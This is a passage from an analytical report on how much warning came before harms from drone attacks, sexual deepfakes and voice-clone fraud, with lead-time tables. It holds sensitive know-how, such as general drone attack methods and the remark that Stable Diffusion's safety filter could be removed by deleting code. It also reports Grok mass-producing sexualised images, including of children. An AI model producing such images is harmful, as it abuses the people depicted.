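| Count of 43 cases, October 2002 | Public | 14 years | 14 years 5 to 7 months |
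| Hezbollah's flight, November 2004 | Public | 11 years 11 months | 12 years 4 to 6 months |
| RAND study, June 2008 | Public | 8 years 4 months | 8 years 9 to 11 months |
| Air base video, August 2014 | Public | 26 months | 31 to 33 months |
| First known IBACS purchase, October 2014 | Sellers, PayPal | 24 months | 29 to 31 months |
| First of the four reports, June 2015 | Public | 16 months | 21 to 23 months |
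| Last known IBACS purchase of the first phase, August 2015 | Sellers, PayPal | 14 months | 19 to 21 months |
| Mission forms, 2015 (hidden trace) | Islamic State | 10 to 21 months | 15 to 28 months |
| Arrests, December 2015 | Police, then public | 10 months | 15 to 17 months |
| Reported failed attempt, December 2015 | Public | 10 months | 15 to 17 months |
| Ramadi workshop, February 2016 | Investigators | 8 months | 13 to 15 months |

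The first deaths came only five to seven months before the peak. Even specialists did not expect such a rapid increase. In October 2016 Rassler judged that the impact of terrorists' drones had so far been "quite limited", though he thought that a bomb drop by Hezbollah that August might be the start of a wave. At the end of January 2017 the Combating Terrorism Center predicted that the Islamic State's bombings would become more frequent and more lethal, and they became more frequent almost at once.

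### How defences responded

Many of the troops around Mosul could do little but shoot at the drones with rifles. General Raymond Thomas, the head of US special operations, described a 24-hour period in early 2017 when 70 drones were in the air, 12 of them overhead at once, and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. The US government had been worrying about small drones and low-flying missiles since at least 2002, and the military had tested equipment for disabling drones but had not fielded enough of it.

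The Pentagon then began a $700 million crash programme to develop defences, including lasers and nets. In the summer of 2017, American aircraft bombed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders said to be responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing the drones. Reported sightings fell to seven in September. It is hard to say how much of that fall was due to the defences, because the group had also lost Mosul, and its workshops there, in July.

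By late April 2017 DJI, the maker of the Phantom, had programmed its drones not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria. A skilled user might have got round the restriction, and it had no effect on home-made drones. It could also have grounded the drones of the Iraqi forces, who had begun to copy the Islamic State's bombing method.

How much of the lead time was usable depends on the protection:

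- An order to leave downed drones alone would probably have prevented the October 2016 deaths. The Facebook post of December 2015 was an actionable warning for this purpose, since it named the group and described a drone packed with explosives. Nobody has recorded how long such an order would have taken to reach every unit, so there is no exact figure, but it needed no equipment and most of the ten months would have remained.
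- The August 2014 video was specific enough for DJI to consider no-fly zones, because it showed who was flying the company's drones and where. If DJI started work only after the October 2016 deaths, it needed about six months. That leaves 20 months of usable lead time before the first deaths and 25 to 27 months before the peak, but only for DJI's own drones and only if the restriction worked.
- Military defences against dropped bombs came too late. The US military reported on 12 January 2017 that the group was bombing Iraqi forces from quadcopters, two to four months before the peak. It took about eight months from then for the attacks to die down, so usable lead time was between minus six and minus four months.

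The order and the no-fly zones cost so little that even weak evidence, such as a Facebook post or a propaganda video, could justify them. A $700 million programme needed stronger evidence, which came only once the Islamic State was already dropping bombs from drones.

### Whether RAND was wrong

Drone bombs killed few people, so RAND's comparison with car bombs was sound on lethality. Military officials put the total at more than a dozen deaths by September 2017, while a single bombing in Iraq in July 2016 killed about 250 people. At the lower rate of 60 drone attacks a month, there would have been 180 in three months, most of which must have killed nobody. Injuries were far more common. A surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten people a day with wounds from drone attacks.

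The comparison was a weaker guide to how useful drones would be, because it treated weapons as alternatives, while the Islamic State used drones to make its other weapons more effective. Operators used the aerial view to guide suicide drivers through damaged streets or help mortar crews correct their aim. Soldiers and residents also had to keep watching the sky, which affected them even when no bomb fell, and a count of deaths leaves out most of these effects.

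Prices had also changed. RAND had expected the cost of drones and cruise missiles to push most attackers towards cheaper methods, according to SpaceNews, but a survey of 202 commercial drones in January 2016 found a median price of $600. The typical drone was still limited, with an average flight time of 18 minutes and a range of 1,400 metres, but that was enough for use on a front line that ran through a city.

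RAND was assessing attacks on the United States, and within that scope its judgement that small drones were a "niche threat" has held up well. The judgement did not cover Mosul and rested partly on 2008 prices, so it would be a mistake to apply it to small drones everywhere and at all times. RAND's advice to concentrate on suppliers also looks sensible after IBACS, although police would have had to follow many more sellers than the nine in the court exhibits.

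### Plots since 2017

Other armed groups soon took up the method. In October 2017 Mexican authorities arrested four men who had a rifle and a commercial drone rigged to drop an explosive. *From Propaganda to Practice* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the Islamic State's branches in West Africa and the Sahel now use drones for both reconnaissance and attacks.

In Western countries, the recorded cases are plots. In 2025, plotters planned to use drones against a football match in Paris, and that October police uncovered a plan to assassinate the Belgian prime minister with a bomb-carrying drone. On 1 May 2026, a court in Phoenix, Arizona, sentenced Marvin Jalo, who as a minor had planned to bomb the city's Pride parade and then attack the fleeing crowd with what he called a "bomb drone".

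The plotters in Hawaii in 2017 and Michigan in 2019 were serving or former members of the US military who wanted drones for reconnaissance. More recent plotters tend to be younger, have less training and want to use the drone itself as the weapon. Islamic State supporters publish illustrated manuals for them, including a series that began in December 2025. Peterson thinks the manuals make it easier to start but do not give readers enough knowledge to carry out an attack.

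The pattern so far fits Rassler's 2016 observation that all four groups with sustained drone programmes controlled territory. A group with workshops and a front line can practise, lose drones and try again, while a teenager in Phoenix has to get everything right without attracting attention. The drone attacks with chemical or radioactive material that Western leaders feared in 2016 have not happened either, but the leaders gave no deadline, so their warnings could still prove correct.

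Purchases may give less warning of such plots than they could have given of IBACS, because a lone attacker needs one drone, not 12 identical batches of parts, and can print some components at home. In 2023, a man in Birmingham, England, built a fixed-wing drone partly from 3D-printed parts to carry an explosive or chemical weapon. Peterson suggests that police get to know the hobbyists who build drones and print parts, since a plotter who gets stuck may ask them for help. In May 2003, the Lashkar-e-Taiba buyer asked on a public forum for model-aircraft enthusiasts how to extend the range of his radio control.

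## Long-range attack drones in Saudi Arabia and Ukraine

The quadcopters that the Islamic State flew over Mosul had a range of about a mile. A long-range attack drone is more like a slow, cheap cruise missile. It has fixed wings, usually a small petrol engine, and satellite navigation that steers it to coordinates entered before take-off, so nobody has to stay within radio range. It explodes when it hits its target, so soldiers call it a one-way drone. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia uses against Ukraine, carries about 45 kilograms of explosives at around 190 kilometres an hour. It has flown more than 1,200 kilometres and costs perhaps $35,000.

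Many parts of a long-range attack drone are ordinary goods. Conflict Armament Research's *Iranian Technology Transfers to Yemen* (2017) describes a Chinese petrol engine found in attack drones in Yemen. The manufacturer said that dealers sold the model on Taobao, Alibaba and eBay, that it kept no records of serial numbers, and that this engine might be a counterfeit. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2020), which monitors the arms embargo, traced another engine from Germany through Greece and Turkey to a logistics company in Iran. Most of the parts the panel examined are dual-use only in the broader sense used in this report, because they are not on any list of arms or dual-use goods. As a result, manufacturers and customs officers rarely know where the parts will end up.

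### Wreckage in Yemen

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, have fought a Saudi-led coalition since 2015. On 19 September 2016, troops from the United Arab Emirates, a member of the coalition, recovered parts of a crashed drone in Marib. Another drone crashed near Aden airport that November, and 11 days later Emirati troops stopped a truck carrying six partly assembled drones.

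The Houthis displayed the same model, the Qasef-1, in February 2017 and claimed to have built it themselves. Conflict Armament Research concluded that it came from Iran. The design was nearly identical to that of Iran's Ababil drone, and the serial numbers began with the same prefix. Some of the numbers were consecutive, which pointed to a single production line. The gyroscopes matched one from an Iranian drone captured in Iraq and had serial numbers close to that gyroscope's.

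*Houthi Drones Used to Attack Patriot Sites*, a note from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says these findings were published on 22 March 2017. According to the findings, Houthi operators programmed the Qasef-1 drone with publicly available coordinates and crashed it into the radars of Patriot air defence batteries, leaving the batteries unable to stop the missiles that followed. The findings came after harm to the coalition's air defences had already begun, and they gave only a weak warning for distant oil plants because the drone could fly 150 kilometres at most.

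The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2018) confirmed that the drones matched the Ababil and found that at least two components had reached Iran after the embargo began in April 2015. The findings leaked on 12 January 2018, according to CSIS's *UN Report Confirms Houthi Missiles of Iranian Origin*. The findings strengthened the evidence about the supplier but did not show that the drones could fly farther.

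In January 2019, the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2019) described a new drone, in use since August 2018, with an estimated range of 1,200 to 1,500 kilometres, which might allow it to reach Riyadh, Abu Dhabi or Dubai. The Panel had information that one had run out of fuel and crashed within 30 kilometres of Riyadh, although Saudi Arabia denied that any such attack took place. The Panel repeatedly asked Saudi Arabia and the Emirates to let it inspect the guidance systems, but never got access.

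### The strike on Abqaiq

The first harm counted here came on 14 May 2019, when drones hit two pumping stations on Saudi Arabia's East-West oil pipeline and shut it down for several days. In August, drones reached the Shaybah oilfield, more than 1,000 kilometres from Houthi territory, but did little damage.

The same month, CSIS's *Iran's Threat to Saudi Critical Infrastructure* rated Abqaiq the most vulnerable of the Saudi plants that stabilise crude oil, making it safe to ship, because its essential equipment stood in a few small areas. Abqaiq is the largest such plant in the world. The brief identified the right target, but it concentrated on missiles and cyberattacks and judged that Iran would find it difficult to do strategic damage to most Saudi infrastructure without starting a wider war.

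On 14 September attackers fired 18 drones and seven cruise missiles at Abqaiq and the Khurais oilfield, according to Saudi figures in Defense News' *Are air defense systems ready to confront drone swarms* (2019). CSIS's *Attack on Saudi Oil Infrastructure* put the loss at about 5.7 million barrels a day, the largest daily disruption of oil supply in history. This attack alone counts as harm at scale. The Houthis claimed responsibility, while the American and Saudi governments blamed Iran, which denied it. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen doubted that the weapons could have flown from Houthi territory. It also found that the drones were the same delta-winged type that had hit the pumping stations in May.

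| Sign | Who could see it at the time | Lead time to pumping stations, May 2019 | Lead time to Abqaiq, September 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wreckage in Marib, September 2016 | Emirati forces | 32 months | 36 months |
| Conflict Armament Research's findings, March 2017 | Public | 26 months | 30 months |
| UN Panel's findings, January 2018 | Security Council, then public | 16 months | 20 months |
| First use of longer-range drone, August 2018 | Coalition forces | About 9 months | About 13 months |
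| UN Panel's range estimate, January 2019 | Security Council, then public | About 4 months | About 8 months |
| Pumping-station attack, May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, then public | – | 4 months |
| CSIS brief on Abqaiq, August 2019 | Public | – | 2 to 6 weeks |

Abqaiq reportedly had Patriot missiles, radar-guided guns and short-range missiles. Saudi Patriots had intercepted more than 100 ballistic missiles from Yemen, according to *The Tactics and Strategic Consequences of the Attack on Oil Installations* by the Polish research institute PISM, but each radar covered only a 120-degree arc. Most of the defences around the targets faced east, and the drones and missiles apparently came in low from the north. The Washington Institute's *Plugging the Gaps in Saudi Arabia’s Air Defenses* estimates that local crews had two to three minutes between detection and impact. Crews on the Yemeni front had learned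 to use human spotters to point their radars at small targets, but the northern crews had not had the same practice.

The May attack was the warning that defenders could have acted on, because it showed the type of drone, the low approach and the attackers' interest in oil facilities. If the Washington Institute is right that those drones came from Iraq, it also showed that an attack could come from the north. The wreckage in Yemen was much better evidence of the supplier than of the next target, and it may have given commanders another reason to look south. American officials quoted in *U.S., Saudi Military Forces Failed to Detect Attack on Oil Facilities* said that the United States and Saudi Arabia had been watching mainly the Yemeni border.

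### Iranian drones in Ukraine

On 11 July 2022 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, announced that Iran was preparing to supply Russia with up to several hundred drones, including some that could carry weapons. He said training might begin that month. He publicly identified the supplier, the buyer and the general type of weapon, but not a model, a target or a date of attack.

Ukraine displayed the wreckage of a Shahed-136 on 13 September, 64 days after Sullivan's announcement, and its officers soon reported that the drones had destroyed artillery near Kharkiv. On 17 October, 98 days after the announcement, a drone attack on Kyiv killed at least four people.

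Governments could have known a good deal about such drones before Russia first used them in Ukraine. About 32 months earlier, in January 2020, the UN Panel had published a description of the type used at Abqaiq, with its delta wing, nose-mounted warhead and rear engine. The Shahed-136 has the same layout. Nothing in the description suggested that Russia would buy such drones, however.

Ukraine had Soviet-built missile batteries, shoulder-fired missiles and a few German anti-aircraft gun vehicles. These could shoot down a Shahed drone, which is slow and noisy, but Ukraine had too few of them to protect every city and power station. Missiles were also expensive. A Stinger costs about $480,000, nearly 14 times as much as a Shahed, and a modern Patriot interceptor costs millions.

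Over the next few years Ukraine built cheaper defences centred on mobile teams with machine guns and thermal cameras. Microphones and radars tracked the drones, jammers disrupted their navigation, and helicopters and fighter aircraft chased some that got through. At one point these defences stopped more than 90 per cent of the Shaheds.

Russia responded by sending more. By mid-2025 it was launching thousands a month, the threshold for harm at scale here, and the share that Ukraine stopped had fallen. Sullivan's warning preceded that point by about three years at most, since Russia may have crossed the threshold earlier. Even a constant interception rate would not have kept the damage constant:

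Drones that get through = drones launched × (1 − share stopped)

A defence that stops 90 per cent of drones lets 20 through if 200 are launched in a month, and 400 if 4,000 are launched. A defence that was adequate in one year could therefore be inadequate two years later, even if it still stopped the same share of drones.

### How much of the warning was usable

Among the better defences, NASAMS, a Norwegian-American missile system that can hit low-flying targets, has the clearest delivery dates. The Pentagon promised Ukraine two on 1 July 2022, and Ukraine's defence minister announced the first arrival on 7 November, 129 days later. That is a reasonable estimate of how long it takes to get an existing system to a country that needs it urgently, although the promise came before Sullivan's announcement, so the delivery was not a response to it.

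No equivalent figure exists for Saudi Arabia, so the table uses the Ukrainian figure for both countries. The last column allows for a delivery 30 days faster or slower. According to Binnie's *Saudi military fends off surge in Houthi attacks*, Saudi defences later coped better with long-range attacks but had yet to face another as difficult as Abqaiq.

| Warning | Harm | Lead time | Usable lead time | With a 30-day margin |
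|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel's range estimate, January 2019 | Abqaiq | 226 to 256 days | +97 to +127 days | +67 to +157 days |
| Pumping-station attack, 14 May 2019 | Abqaiq | 123 days | −6 days | −36 to +24 days |
| Sullivan's announcement, 11 July 2022 | First use in Ukraine | 64 days | −65 days | −95 to −35 days |
| Sullivan's announcement, 11 July 2022 | Attack on Kyiv | 98 days | −31 days | −61 to −1 days |

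The first row overstates the usable warning. The January 2019 estimate concerned a different drone flying from Yemen, and a new air-defense battery would have helped only if commanders had put it at Abqaiq. Counting from the May attack, Saudi Arabia had almost exactly enough time to bring in one new system. It probably had time for simpler steps, such as turning some radars north and posting spotters, but the table leaves their usable lead time blank because there is no evidence of how long they take.

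Every usable lead time calculated for Ukraine is negative, and one air-defence battery would not have protected the whole country in any case. This report also gives no usable lead time for the mass attacks of 2025, because there was no fixed level of defence that Ukraine could finish building.

### Warnings for countries outside the war

Anyone could watch these attacks online. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb showed that drones could reach distant air bases without flying far. Ukrainian agents hid small quadcopters under the false roofs of trailers and had trucks take them deep into Russia. Pilots then used the Russian mobile phone network to fly them into parked military aircraft, and software could finish the approach if the signal failed.

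Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, see the operation as a blueprint for attacks elsewhere, including in countries at peace. For the commander of an air base, it was an actionable warning because it revealed a method and a kind of target. The obvious precautions are to put aircraft under cover and pay attention to trucks parked nearby. A city's police chief could learn much less from video of the operation. Radio sensors can miss custom-built drones, and radar can miss small ones. Detection equipment also covers only a small area, so someone still has to choose which stadiums, power stations and airports to protect.

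A distant war also does not show who might attack elsewhere or when. Extremists would find it hard to match the planning behind Spiderweb, even though they could buy similar drones.

In 2025 drone sightings led many European airports to suspend flights, including Copenhagen for about four hours on 22 September. These disruptions do not mark the end of the warning period that began with Spiderweb, because they involved no bombs and no known launches from trucks. Sightings do not establish who was flying the drones, and some do not establish that there was a drone at all. A closer precedent than Spiderweb was the similar disruption at Gatwick, near London, in December 2018.

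Britain expanded police powers over drones in the Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021, two to three years after Gatwick. Another European government that had started right after Gatwick and worked at the same pace would have had similar powers in place 45 to 57 months before the Copenhagen closure. This lead time covers only legal powers, and police also need equipment to find a drone and a safe way to bring it down.

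Many governments acted only after the 2025 disruptions. By March 2026 Germany was preparing to let its armed forces bring down drones over critical infrastructure and was still drafting new powers for its police, according to Paterson and Khalil. The European Union's planned "Drone Wall", a network to detect and stop hostile drones, had stalled for lack of coordination and political support. DJI had once programmed its drones to stay out of parts of Iraq and Syria, but in November 2025 it announced that it would replace its remaining no-fly restrictions with warnings that pilots could ignore.

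## Synthetic sexual images of real people

Someone who wants to put a real woman's face into a pornographic video needs photographs of her, a computer and free software. These are easier to get than the parts, workshop or friendly government that an armed group needed for long-range drones. Researchers openly published much of the work behind that software between 2014 and 2017, with films, games and video calls in mind.

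People had been using ordinary photo editors to paste celebrities' faces onto naked bodies for years. This section dates a later hazard, software that learns from example pictures and then automatically generates a sexual image or video of a real person.

### How the software works

The face-swapping software that first spread on Reddit used an encoder and two decoders. The encoder reduces a picture of a face to a list of numbers that capture its expression, angle and lighting, and a decoder turns the numbers back into a picture. The user trains one encoder on photographs of two people and a separate decoder for each person. To make a fake, the software passes each frame of a video of the first person through the encoder and then through the second person's decoder, which produces the second person's face with the first person's expression.

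A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two programs trained against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared them to counterfeiters and police. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into an image. The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that an image x is real. Training adjusts D to raise the following value and G to lower it:

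V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

In theory the contest ends when the fakes are so good that D rates every image as 50 per cent likely to be real.

Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion (2022), learn to remove random noise from pictures. They start from noise, or from a photograph with one area blanked out, and refine the image step by step until it fits a written description. "Nudification" tools use such methods to replace the clothes in a photograph with an invented body.

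### What the researchers foresaw

In June 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues published their paper on generative adversarial networks (GANs). They tested the method on handwritten digits, faces and small photographs, and did not discuss misuse. The paper is a distant sign of the later abuse, partly because the first face-swapping software did not need a GAN.

*Face2Face*, which Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues presented in 2016, was a much closer precursor. It let a person at a webcam control the face of someone in an existing video, at about 28 frames a second on a desktop computer. The demonstration videos included Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump. The paper's predicted uses were in virtual reality, teleconferencing and dubbing, and it mentioned no harmful ones.

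In *Synthesizing Obama* (July 2017), Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman generated video of Barack Obama's mouth to match recordings of his voice. They trained the system on 14 hours of his weekly addresses and thought it would be hard to repeat with people who were not celebrities, because hours of footage of them would be difficult to find. Two years later, a commercial face-swapping service needed only 250 photographs, so the lack of footage did not protect private people for long.

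The Obama paper did not discuss misuse either, but its co-author Seitz said in the University of Washington's *Lip-syncing Obama* (2017) that the team had "very consciously decided against" putting other people's words into someone's mouth. The university added that the method might help to detect fakes. The *Face2Face* team also worked on detection. Both groups were evidently worried about forgery. In its 2017 article *Facial Manipulation Technology*, FuJo also warned of misuse in a climate of "fake news".

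In HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Face2Face*, an anonymous reader came closer to predicting what happened. The reader imagined a boy using a former girlfriend's YouTube videos to fake a sexual message from her, and predicted that this could get "super messy in high schools". The comment has no date, so it cannot count as the first indicator, but it shows that predicting the abuse took no technical expertise. Anyone who remembered how people had misused photo editors could have made the same guess.

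### The Reddit forum

On 2 November 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" created a forum of the same name for pornographic videos with celebrities' faces, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019). On 11 December *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here* (Cole, 2017) told the wider public about a video that used the face of the actress Gal Gadot. By mid-January 2018 forum members had made FakeApp, which let people without programming skills make such videos, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*. At the end of that month Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news, and the internet isn't ready* (2018) reported that tens of thousands of people were using an app to make them, and that the targets included ordinary people as well as celebrities.

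The mousepox experiment and the Aurora generator test showed what was possible without hurting anyone, but the first deepfakes used real women without their consent. This means the first clear sign of this hazard was also the first harm, and the lead time was zero. If the first harm is dated from the first private victims instead, the lead time is still less than three months.

The websites reacted fairly quickly. Discord and Gfycat banned deepfakes in January 2018, and Pornhub and Twitter followed in early February, according to Jezebel's *'Deepfake' Pornography Has Been Banned From Reddit*. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February, 97 days after its creation and 58 days after Cole's article. By then it had more than 91,000 subscribers, according to The Week's *Deepfakes*. If 58 days is a fair measure of Reddit's response time, the usable lead time before the first harm was minus 58 days.

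### From thousands of videos to millions of images

The software remained available after the forum closed, because its creator had released the code and other programmers were improving it. Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, tried to measure the spread by counting deepfake videos on the English-speaking internet. It found 7,964 in December 2018 and 14,678 about seven months later. Pornography sites hosted 96 per cent of the later total, with 13,254 videos on sites devoted to deepfakes and 802 on mainstream sites. The four largest deepfake pornography sites had received more than 134 million views.

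Every person whose face appeared in the pornographic videos that Ajder and colleagues analysed was a woman, and 99 per cent worked in entertainment. The 99 per cent figure is weak evidence about private victims, because it comes from the five largest public sites, where visitors look for famous names. A video that a man makes of a colleague and sends to his friends would not appear in the count. In January 2019, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* had already described private women as targets.

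DeepNude made private individuals much easier to target. Its website opened on 23 June 2019, offering a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. A critical article four days later gave an accurate warning but also advertised the program, and so many people tried to download it that the site went down within a day. The creators withdrew the program, saying that "the world is not ready for DeepNude", but copies were already circulating. The next month they sold the business through an online marketplace, where they had listed it for $30,000.

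In October 2020 Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, described a Telegram bot that also made fake nudes. It found that users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women by the end of July, and that most of the women were private individuals. In September 2023 families in Almendralejo, Spain, discovered that boys had made fake nudes of more than 20 local girls. A similar case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, became public that autumn. The schools had no special connection with technology, and the boys needed only an app and photographs of their classmates.

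The practice reached a large social network around the end of 2025, when X, formerly Twitter, let users edit pictures in one click with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates from a sample that Grok then produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 190 a minute, including 23,000 of children.

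"Sexualised" covers more than nudity, and the estimate does not show how many of the pictures depicted real people who had not consented. But even if only one in 30 did, that would be 100,000 images in less than a fortnight. The threshold for harm at scale here is 100,000 non-consensual sexual images of real people in a month, and Grok very probably passed it by January 2026. Nobody has a full count of what nudification services produce, so they may have passed it earlier, which makes the figures in the last column maximums.

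| Sign | Who could see it at the time | Lead time to first harm, November 2017 | Lead time to harm at scale, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN paper, June 2014 | Public | 3 years 5 months | 11 years 7 months |
| *Face2Face*, early 2016 | Public | About 20 months | About 9 years 10 months |
| Synthetic Obama video, July 2017 | Public | 4 months | 8 years 6 months |
| Reddit forum, November 2017 | Forum users, Reddit | None | 8 years 2 months |
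| Cole's article, December 2017 | Public | – | 8 years 1 month |
| FakeApp, January 2018 | Public | – | 8 years |
| DeepNude, June 2019 | Public | – | 6 years 7 months |
| Sensity's report on the Telegram bot, October 2020 | Public | – | 5 years 3 months |
| Almendralejo case, September 2023 | Public | – | 2 years 4 months |

The interval from first harm to harm at scale was therefore at most 8 years 2 months. If harm at scale were defined by a much lower threshold, 10,000 deepfake pornographic videos online, the interval would be 13 to 20 months, because Deeptrace's count passed 10,000 between December 2018 and July 2019.

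### Laws and platform rules

Reddit's revised rule covered sexual images made or posted without permission, "including depictions that have been faked", as The Mary Sue's *Our AI-generated dystopia* quotes it. US legislators took longer. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to faked ones in July 2019, but Congress did not pass a national law, the Take It Down Act, until 2025. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them.

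| Response | Date | Time after first harm | Time before or after harm at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's ban | February 2018 | 3 months | 7 years 11 months before |
| Virginia's law | July 2019 | 20 months | 6 years 6 months before |
| Offence of sharing faked intimate images, England and Wales | January 2024 | 6 years 2 months | 2 years before |
| Take It Down Act signed | May 2025 | 7 years 6 months | 8 months before |
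| Platforms' duty to remove images | May 2026 | 8 years 6 months | 4 months after |

Platforms had to comply with the bill 23 months after senators introduced it in June 2024. Cole's article was an actionable warning for lawmakers because it identified the method, the use and the kind of victim. If Congress had started then and worked at the same pace, platforms would have had to comply 6 years 2 months before January 2026. Starting in February 2024, a few months after the school cases became public, would still have been just early enough.

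The Act requires a platform to take down an image and its copies within 48 hours of a request, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), which reprints advice from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. This helps someone whose picture is on a website, but only once they have found it. It is a poor defence against mass production, since at 190 images a minute Grok would have made about 547,000 more in those 48 hours.

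Newsroom America reported that the commission had warned a dozen websites to comply by 20 May 2026, a day after the duty began. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could complain if a platform failed to remove an image within 48 hours. States have acted more directly against the makers of the images. According to Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026), the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, on 23 November. They allege that the company built Grok's "spicy mode" to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Musk has denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok.

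Minnesota went further and banned nudification technology itself, and xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026) condemns such apps but thinks the ban is so broad that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. The dispute helps explain why lawmakers were slow. A ban on sharing a particular image is fairly easy to write, but a ban on the tool may also cover software with many lawful uses.

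Companies could have acted without waiting for a law. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) pointed out that image generators could remove clothes from existing photographs, and described precautions already in use. OpenAI had filtered sexual images out of the training data for DALL-E 2, and other developers blocked certain requests. Such filters work best when the developer keeps control of the model. People could run early versions of Stable Diffusion on their own computers and switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

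xAI ran Grok on its own systems and so had that control. It announced restrictions in January 2026, but in June dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Those could have been old images. Stronger evidence that the restrictions were inadequate came in September, when a Canadian child protection organisation found that Grok was still generating banned content, as reported by Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*.

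The time needed to build an effective filter is therefore unknown, so its usable lead time is left blank. But X could have kept the one-click editing feature off its network until a filter worked. That precaution would have taken no time, so all of the 25 to 36 months between Anderljung and Hazell's paper and January 2026 was usable for it.

### Whether fear of political deception drew attention away

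Critics of the public debate say that people worried about fake speeches by presidents while the real victims were women in fake pornography. There is good evidence that people worried about political fakes. Rolling Stone's *Face-Swapping Porn* carried the subtitle "How a Creepy Internet Trend Could Threaten Democracy". In April 2018 BuzzFeed published a fake Obama video to warn about disinformation. Resnick (2018), in *Deepfakes and Fake Media are Coming for our Memories*, notes that BuzzFeed made the video with FakeApp, the tool people were using for pornography. Ajder and colleagues observed that much of the media attention went to cyberattacks and threats to democracy. Their own report found that 96 per cent of deepfakes were pornographic, but it has three pages on pornography and six on politics and cybersecurity.

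The best reply is that people noticed the sexual abuse early. Cole's first article was about deepfake pornography, the big platforms banned it within two months, and Virginia's 2019 law came before any American state had banned election deepfakes. When Deeptrace published its count, Cox made the critics' point in his headline, *Most deepfakes are porn harassment, not fake news*. Fear of political deception may have helped the victims by interesting editors and politicians who would have ignored a story about pornography. There is no evidence that Congress would have acted sooner if nobody had mentioned elections.

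The reply defeats the claim that political fears hid the abuse, but it is less convincing against the narrower complaint that those fears encouraged the wrong remedy. People worried about deception want a way to tell real videos from fakes. The Register's *Uh oh! Here's yet more AI that creates creepy fake talking heads* (2018) reported that researchers in the field were calling for better detection and watermarks. The US military's research agency was already paying for such work. Detection can help a platform find images to remove, but proving that a picture is fake does not undo the humiliation of having classmates pass it round. Even the paid version of DeepNude stamped its pictures "fake", and customers still wanted them.

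## Cloned voices and faces in fraud and elections

The first deepfake videos harmed women as soon as they appeared. There was more warning before voice cloning caused harm, with nearly two years between a widely reported demonstration and the first reported fraud. People warned from 2018 onwards that deepfakes would disrupt elections, but those warnings have a much more mixed record.

### From demonstrations to the first reported fraud

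At Google DeepMind, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, described a neural network that generates speech as a string of tens of thousands of tiny samples per second. It calculates how likely each possible value of the next sample is, given all the earlier ones. If x₁ to x_T are the samples and s identifies the speaker, the probability of a whole recording is:

P(x₁, …, x_T | s) = P(x₁ | s) × P(x₂ | x₁, s) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁, s)

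Changing s changes the voice, so one network could imitate many speakers. Listeners rated its English and Mandarin speech as significantly more natural than that of the best existing systems. But the network had to learn each speaker during training, so a fraudster could not clone a stranger's voice just by giving it a short recording.

Later systems removed most of that obstacle. Adobe's VoCo needed 20 minutes of someone's speech in 2016, and the Canadian start-up Lyrebird needed one minute the following year, according to New Scientist's *Baidu can clone your voice after hearing just a minute of audio* (2018). AI Business reported on Lyrebird's system on 25 April 2017 in *Lyrebird's AI can Clone Any Voice*. Scientific American reported that Lyrebird demonstrated the system with an invented conversation between Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, and hoped to sell it for audiobooks,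 digital assistants and people with speech disabilities. The company's website warned that people could use the technology for fraud. The warning was accurate, but it was a weak signal because it did not identify who would be defrauded or how.

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. According to Gizmodo, he thought he recognised his boss's slight German accent and the "melody" of his voice. The Next Web's *Fraudsters deepfake CEO’s voice to trick manager into transferring $243,000* (2019) attributes the voice to commercially available software.

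The evidence that AI was involved is weak. All these accounts rely on a Wall Street Journal article, which was based on information from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, which would not name the companies. A good impressionist could also have imitated the accent and melody of the voice. The case counts here as the first reported fraud, but if the caller was an impressionist, the first harm from a cloned voice came later and the lead times were longer.

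### Arup and Fideuram

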